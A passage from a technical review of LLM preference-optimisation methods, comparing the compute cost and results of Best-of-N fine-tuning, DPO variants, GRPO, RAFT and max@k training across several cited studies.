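*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three online methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round and eight H100 GPUs. XPO is online DPO with an exploration bonus. INPO, like WIND, trains toward the equilibrium of a game between policies. XPO and INPO both draw many responses per prompt and keep the 70% of candidate pairs with the widest reward gaps, so they resemble the Best-of-N loops described earlier. DENPO, the paper's method, uses the same kind of game as INPO but trains a second policy to find informative opponents.

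| Method | Responses per prompt | Tokens generated per round | Optimiser steps per round | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 8 | 54 million | 109 | 7.17 |
| XPO | 16 | 100 million | 217 | 12.54 |
| DENPO | 8 | 68 million | 311 | 15.92 |

A round of DENPO takes 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as a round of INPO, although Nan and colleagues say DENPO does not need substantially more compute than the other methods. DENPO and INPO generate the same number of responses, so most of the difference probably comes from training DENPO's second policy.

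After three rounds each, DENPO had an average LC win rate of 58.3% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, against 53.7% for INPO and 47.1% for XPO. Equal rounds gave DENPO much more computation than INPO, so Nan and colleagues also compared single runs with similar GPU-hours:

| Method | Rounds | GPU-hours | LC win rate, GPT-4o mini | LC win rate, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
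| XPO | 3 | 37.7 | 45.7% | 40.4% | 6.97 | 42.6% |
| DENPO | 2 | 31.3 | 57.4% | 45.8% | 7.08 | 52.2% |
| INPO | 6 | 45.9 | 45.6% | 37.8% | 6.66 | 33.8% |
| DENPO | 3 | 47.9 | 57.9% | 46.5% | 7.08 | 54.0% |

DENPO's lead over INPO grows to 12 points in the first LC column, but only because INPO got worse with more rounds. The lead is about 4 points over INPO's best earlier checkpoint, which reached 54.0%. INPO might have made better use of the extra GPU-hours with more samples per prompt or a smaller step size.

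With a small budget, the ranking may reverse. INPO was probably the better choice at around 16 GPU-hours, because one round of DENPO takes slightly more GPU time than two rounds of INPO, and DENPO was behind INPO on both LC measures after one round each.

How efficient a method looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Two rounds of DENPO beat three rounds of INPO with fewer responses (320,000 versus 480,000), but used about 50% more GPU-hours. Comparisons at equal numbers of training steps have the same problem, because some methods generate more responses per step. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), each step of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates three times as many responses as a step of GRPO.

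### Stopping weak candidates early

A bad response often looks bad before it is finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores responses during generation and stops those that are unlikely to win. If 16 responses would each run to 1,000 tokens and the system stops half of them after 250, it generates 10,000 tokens instead of 16,000, or 38% fewer. The result is the same as full Best-of-N unless the system stops the response that would have won. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites earlier work that stopped 50% to 75% of samples early with little loss of performance. A stricter threshold saves more tokens but stops more responses that would have turned out well.

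Stopping weak candidates early suits fine-tuning on winners, which never uses the losers. Preference pairs also need a rejected response, and the weakest responses are the unfinished ones, so a developer would have to let a few weak candidates run to the end. *Divergent Paths* (2026) has a similar option for GRPO. It stops a response once a predictor gives a high probability of success or failure, and uses the prediction as the reward, but it can require some responses in each group to finish.

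Another option is to stop drawing new responses. After each one, *BEACON* updates its estimate of how the prompt's scores are distributed, and it stops when the expected gain from another draw is less than the draw's cost. The table compares it with best-of-32 on AlpacaEval 2, using the same reward model:

| Model | Win rate, best-of-32 | Win rate, *BEACON* | Average samples, *BEACON* |
|---|---|---|---|
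| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

These are savings of 55% to 88% over best-of-32, which is easy to improve on because its last samples add so little. A fixed best-of-8 would also save 75%. Theory suggests that adaptive stopping itself saves less. If scores follow a known bell curve, stopping at the first response in the top eighth takes eight draws on average and gives about the same average score as a fixed best-of-12, a saving of about a third.

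Measured savings on school mathematics are about that size or smaller. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), adaptive sampling used 29.7% fewer samples than a fixed N of 16 for Phi-3-medium, but only 14.4% fewer for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Drawing responses one at a time makes a user wait longer, so *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws them in small batches and stops when a response passes a threshold. The delay matters less when the responses are for training data, since the GPUs can work on other prompts in the meantime.

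Cutting generation time shortens the whole run by a smaller percentage. If generation takes 60% of the total time, cutting it by 38% shortens the run by 23%. Gholipour and colleagues found reported improvements in both generation speed and the amount of generation needed for learning for only 12 of the 80 methods they compared, so it is hard to tell how much the two improvements save together.

### Reusing samples and spreading them over rounds

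Once a developer has generated and scored a set of responses, further experiments on it take little extra compute. Yao and colleagues trained with KTO, DPO and two other losses on data from the same pool. If each run took 0.6 hours, four runs would take 15.6 A100-hours in total, including generating and scoring the data once, compared with 55.2 if each run had generated and scored its own. But a different policy needs a new set, because the responses have to come from the model being trained.

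A system can also process each prompt once instead of N times, since all N responses share it. *RLHFless* (2026) does this, releases idle GPUs, and adjusts the number of GPUs to the workload. Training ran up to 1.35 times faster and cost up to 44.8% less than on the same system without these features. GRPO gained more than PPO because it generates more samples.

Old responses can also speed up the generation of new ones. *SRT* (2026) found that a model's responses to the same question are often similar across passes through the data. *SRT* uses the earlier responses to guess upcoming tokens, and the model can check several guesses at once. A small second model could make the guesses instead, but *NgramRL* (2026) points out that it would need GPU memory that training has already filled.

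The largest potential saving comes from using a small N over several rounds. By the rule for repeated selection, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64. With fine-tuning on the winners, the costs per prompt are:

| Plan | Responses per prompt | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-64 | 64 | 131 |
| Two rounds of best-of-8 | 16 | 38 |
| Three rounds of best-of-4 | 12 | 33 |
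| Six rounds of best-of-2 | 12 | 42 |

Best-of-2 uses more compute than best-of-4 here because it needs twice as many updates for the same number of responses. Real policies copy each target imperfectly, so they would need more rounds, and the saving would be smaller than the 75% in the table.

Training in several rounds doesn't necessarily require more samples. *MaPPO* (2025) pairs the best of eight responses with the worst. Its iterative version splits the prompts into three equal parts and uses one part per round, so three rounds generate no more responses than a single offline pass over all the prompts. The later responses also come from a more recent policy, but each round trains on only a third of the prompts.

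## How Best-of-N training compares with iterative policy optimisation

Given the same samples and scores, training methods differ mainly in how much each response's probability rises or falls. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Leaving out clipping and KL penalties, one update changes the policy's parameters in the direction

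$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A positive weight $w_i$ pushes a response's probability up, and a negative weight pushes it down.

### Four ways to weight the same samples

| Method | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the winner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO, best against worst (times a common factor) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
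| GRPO | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Gradient for the expected best of four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only the pattern within each row matters, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

Fine-tuning on the winner minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_4 \mid x)$, so only the winner has a weight, and that weight doesn't depend on its margin over the other responses. The update would be the same if the winner had scored 0.61, or if all four responses were terrible.

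Differentiating the DPO loss gives the best and worst responses weights of $+1$ and $-1$, both multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the gap between their $\Delta$ terms. This factor doesn't depend on the rewards, so DPO doesn't use the size of the reward gap. It also doesn't use the two middle responses.

For GRPO, the group's mean reward is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so the highest-scoring response gets a weight of (0.9 − 0.55)/0.25 = 1.4. All four responses contribute to the update, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If the scores were ten times closer together, the weights would be the same, even if the remaining differences were only noise.

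The objective in the last row is the expected highest reward among four samples. Its basic policy gradient weights every response by the group's highest score, 0.9. We can subtract from each response's weight the best score among the other three without changing the average gradient, because that score doesn't depend on the response itself. The top response then gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the other three get 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. This amounts to fine-tuning on the top response in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. The two lowest scores don't affect the update, and if two responses tie for first place, every weight is zero and the group provides no training signal.

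*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer weighting, which trains the policy towards a target distribution that exponentially favours higher-scoring candidates. If the four responses are initially equally likely and the method's step size and temperature are both 1, the weights are about −0.08, −0.02, 0.00 and 0.09. The only experiment compares the method with DPO on a model with 410 million parameters, so how it compares with GRPO or PPO is unknown.

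The weightings also react differently to mistakes by the reward model. If it gave the last response 5.9 instead of 0.9, the weights for fine-tuning and DPO would not change. GRPO's top weight would rise only to 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. The weight for the expected best of four would jump from 0.3 to 5.3. J-BOND's reliance on ranks may partly explain why it earned more reward than REINFORCE at the same drift.

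### When the losers' weights matter

When samples are drawn fresh from the current policy, fine-tuning only on the winner has the same average effect as weighting the winner positively and the losers negatively. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages zero over the policy's own samples. Adding the same constant to the weights of all four samples therefore leaves the average update unchanged. For example, weights of 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same average effect as −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75.

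*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on winners is a form of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for winners and 0 for other responses. In our example, a response's average reward is its chance of beating three others, which is $q^3$ if there are no ties. Fine-tuning on winners is therefore a kind of policy optimisation when every update uses new samples.

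The equivalence fails when the samples come from a fixed dataset or an earlier policy. The gradients no longer average to zero, and explicitly lowering the losers' probabilities has a different effect from raising the winner's alone. Methods that ignore losers should therefore be at a greater disadvantage offline.

### Fresh samples and pushing down bad responses

An influential early study separated these two factors. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, classified methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they explicitly lower the probability of bad responses:

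| | Only raises good responses | Also lowers bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | One-shot fine-tuning on winners | Offline DPO and IPO |
| Fresh samples | RAFT and ReST | PPO, REINFORCE and online DPO |

Experiments tested these methods on language models with artificial rewards based on response length. One task rewarded the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. Another rewarded responses of average length for the dataset, which the model already produced often. A third also rewarded short responses, but 95% of its preference data was artificially shortened text, unlike the model's own output.

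In both tasks that rewarded brevity, DPO on a fixed dataset shortened responses much more than fine-tuning on the preferred responses did. When average-length responses were best, the two methods performed about the same. Similarly, PPO learned faster with frequent small batches from the current policy than with large batches that became stale, but only when the best responses were rare at the start.

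Online DPO combines the benefits of sampling new responses during training and making bad ones less likely. It performed best on the two brevity tasks, ahead of offline DPO, PPO and online fine-tuning.

Tajwar and colleagues ran the most direct test of Best-of-N training on a toy problem, with responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They fine-tuned offline on winning responses, and adding a term that lowered the probability of bad responses improved the policy substantially and brought its performance close to IPO's. On real preference data, with Pythia 1.4B and Mistral 7B, offline DPO also gained more reward than fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

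Reusing each batch for a second update improved fine-tuning on Best-of-N winners, but many more updates made the policy worse. PPO could make eight updates per batch without this decline, probably because clipping limits the influence of samples that no longer match the policy.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute these results to the difference between forward and reverse KL. Offline fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, whereas sampling new responses during training or lowering the probability of bad ones works more like minimising the reverse KL, so the policy concentrates on a few good kinds of response more quickly. This helps most when good responses are rare.

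Later work broadly confirms both effects but differs on their relative importance. Tang and colleagues also found that fresh samples helped, in experiments that varied only the source of the responses. The evidence on lowering the probability of bad responses is more mixed. In experiments with checkable answers, it mattered very little for some models and prevented a collapse for others.

### RAFT against GRPO and PPO on checkable answers

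In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT, which fine-tunes on winning responses, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 prompts from a set of about 860,000 problems and sampled four responses to each. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. RAFT trained on every correct response, not on a single winner per prompt.

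They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the samples. It weights each token by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips this ratio as PPO does. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
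| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 2.5 on the Llama model. Correcting for stale samples with clipped importance ratios reduced the gaps to 0.2 and 0.8 points. Without clipping, the ratios made RAFT worse. Iterative DPO scored lowest among the trained Qwen models, but it ran on a different codebase, so the loss function may not be the only cause.

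RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the policy stopped exploring new ways to solve problems. In a supporting experiment, they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Entropy then stayed steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

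The weights suggest one reason for the difference in entropy. Each cell below gives the weight of a correct response, then that of a wrong one:

| Correct responses out of four | RAFT | REINFORCE | GRPO | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −1 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |
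| 4 | 1 / – | 1 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |

When all four responses are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RAFT trains on all of them. On fresh samples, these extra updates cancel out on average. Each batch still pushes the policy towards the correct solutions it happened to sample, and repeating this can narrow its output. This may be why the entropy result differs from the result in *Learning from Saturated Data*, where a model trained on correct answers found more solutions in eight attempts than one trained with DPO. The variety of a model's output may depend as much on the number of training rounds as on the use of wrong answers.

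Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong from REINFORCE improved reward the most, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores these prompts. When REINFORCE filtered out both all-wrong and all-correct prompts, it scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

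One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group's mean from REINFORCE's rewards also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, but it increased the KL divergence without raising the reward. Filtering clearly helped, but it may not account for GRPO's advantage.

Smaller models can depend much more on negative feedback. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. GRPO-positive is GRPO with all negative weights set to zero. The table shows average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

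| Model | RAFT | GRPO-positive | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.7% | 17.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.0% | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.0% | 35.7% | 37.3% |

RAFT cut the smallest model's accuracy by more than half, from 19.8% before training. The model's responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. Negative feedback added at most 1.6 points for the two larger models, so Carrino and colleagues' description of it as indispensable is too strong for those models. The reward may have contributed to the smallest model's collapse, because it gave 0.1 points for correct formatting, and a well-formatted wrong answer could therefore score highest whenever all eight answers were wrong.

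Both studies use checkable answers instead of learned preferences. A correctness check has no preference errors for the policy to exploit, although a formatting bonus can still cause problems. The correctness check also gives many responses the same score, whereas a reward model usually ranks all of them. The small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO may therefore not carry over to open-ended conversation, where the quality of the reward model also matters.

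### How much an offline method can recover

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO uses fresh samples, which it typically labels with a separate reward model trained on the original preference pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, measured how much the reward model contributes.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. In each round, it paired the best of eight responses with the worst. It used no more original preference labels than offline DPO.

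Their offline method, DP3O, also trains a separate preference model but generates no new responses. It uses the model's estimate $\hat{p}$ of the probability that people would prefer the chosen response, and trains the policy to match

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha = 1$, where the target is always 100%. If the preference model gives bread answer D a 69% chance of beating B and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 84.5%. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap, where $\beta\,[\Delta_\pi(x,D) - \Delta_\pi(x,B)]$ is about 1.7.

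The table shows win rates against the starting model and the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Against starting model | Against chosen responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 9.4 points on average, and DP3O closed about half of that gap (4.7 points). It closed 71% of the gap in comparisons with the starting model but only 40% in comparisons with the chosen responses. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given these figures. DP3O did take 42% less time to train, but iterative DPO was still improving quickly in its last round.

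Another experiment kept the fresh samples but labelled them with the policy's own log-ratios instead of a separate reward model, and averaged 66.8%. Fresh samples alone thus added about 3.5 points to offline DPO, and the separate reward model added another 5.9. Combining the iterative loop with DP3O's soft targets gave the best result, 74.3%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a separate preference model is easier to learn because it produces one score per response, while DPO expresses preferences through the probability of every token. In a test with random preference labels, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, but the separate model stayed near chance.

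A poor preference model can reverse the ranking of the methods. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 54.4%, compared with 59.6% for DP3O. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%. Each round of iterative DPO trained on more of the preference model's mistakes, and DPO treated every label as certain.

### Training a model for N attempts

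The methods discussed so far try to improve a single response, but training can also optimise the best of N responses directly, as the max@k objective does. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed supervised and reinforcement learning methods to do this in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They found that the trained models mixed their best responses with more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better.

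With checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. It equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, so its slope is

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds about 5.6 points to pass@8 on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, but only 0.06 points on a prompt it solves half the time. Training for pass@8 therefore gives more weight to hard prompts, whereas ordinary training weights both improvements equally.

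The max@k objective extends this to rewards that are not simply right or wrong. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derived a way to estimate its gradient from any group of at least $k$ responses by averaging over all subsets of size $k$. With $k = 4$ and four responses, their preferred version gives the responses weights of 0, 0, 0 and 0.3.

On competition mathematics, training Gemma 2 9B for $k = 8$ instead of $k = 1$ raised pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing $k$ during training can improve both measures.

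*The Best of N Worlds* derives the same gradient differently, by turning max@k into ordinary policy optimisation with transformed rewards. This makes existing noise-reduction methods applicable to max@k and provides the basis for training on samples from an earlier policy.

Weights such as 0, 0, 0, 0.3 give the right gradient on average, but they are never negative, which makes individual updates noisier. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights sum to zero by comparing, for each response, the average best score in groups that include it with the average in groups that don't.

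This needs at least one more sample than $k$. With our four responses and $k = 3$, every group of three that includes the 0.9 response has a maximum of 0.9, and the only group without it has a maximum of 0.6, so that response's weight is 0.3. Each of the other responses belongs to three groups, whose maxima are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 and average 0.8. The group without that response has a maximum of 0.9, so its weight is −0.1. The uncentred weights for the same goal would be 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.33.

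Centring the weights raised pass@256 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 5.2% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced gradient variance by 77.4% on average.

A higher pass@k doesn't guarantee better answers for users, because pass@k counts a prompt as solved even if a reward model would pick a wrong response. These gains therefore matter most when the system can check answers, as with code tests or formal proofs.

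### When choosing beats learning

Sometimes it is better to leave the policy unchanged and train only the reward model. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) mathematically compares two options for models that generate strings of bits. One option trains a new model on good responses. The other trains a reward model and uses it to select from the original model's samples.

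Supervised fine-tuning outperforms Best-of-N when the models being trained can represent the correct solution (the realisable setting), because its error depends more favourably on response length as data grows. Otherwise, Best-of-N can learn faster from additional data or handle long responses better, depending on what the models fail to represent.

The two-sentence bread answer from the discussion of distillation illustrates one such failure. The policy there can't condition its second sentence on the style of its first, so it mixes styles half the time, however many good answers of both styles it is fine-tuned on. If a reward model can recognise mixed answers, selecting the best of two samples reduces their share to 25%, and selecting the best of four reduces it to about 6%.

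Seamus and colleagues study a simplified problem and fine-tune on existing good responses. They don't directly compare Best-of-N with PPO or GRPO, but their result gives a reason to keep selecting among responses at inference when a trained policy has stopped improving but the reward model can still rank the policy's good answers above its bad ones.

### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | Approach | Supporting result |
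|---|---|---|
| The model already writes good responses often | Fine-tuning on winners | In the average-length task of Tajwar and colleagues, more complex methods had little or no advantage |
| Good responses are rare at the start | Online DPO | It did best in both of their tasks that rewarded brevity |
| Answers are checkable and training is short | RAFT++ | It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues |
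| Answers are checkable and training is long | GRPO, or REINFORCE with filtering | Both finished slightly ahead of RAFT++ on both models |
| The model is very small | GRPO | RAFT reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 8.7% in the experiments of Carrino and colleagues |
| The preference model is accurate and new samples are affordable | Iterative DPO | It beat offline DPO by 9.4 points in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues |
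| Preference labels are very noisy | Offline training with soft targets | DP3O beat iterative DPO by 5.2 points with 30% of labels flipped |
| The system can check several answers per query | Max@k training | Training for eight attempts added 5.5 points to pass@8 in the experiments of Walder and Karkhanis |
| The policy can't represent the good responses, but a reward model can recognise them | Best-of-N at inference | Seamus and colleagues prove that it can learn faster in some such cases |
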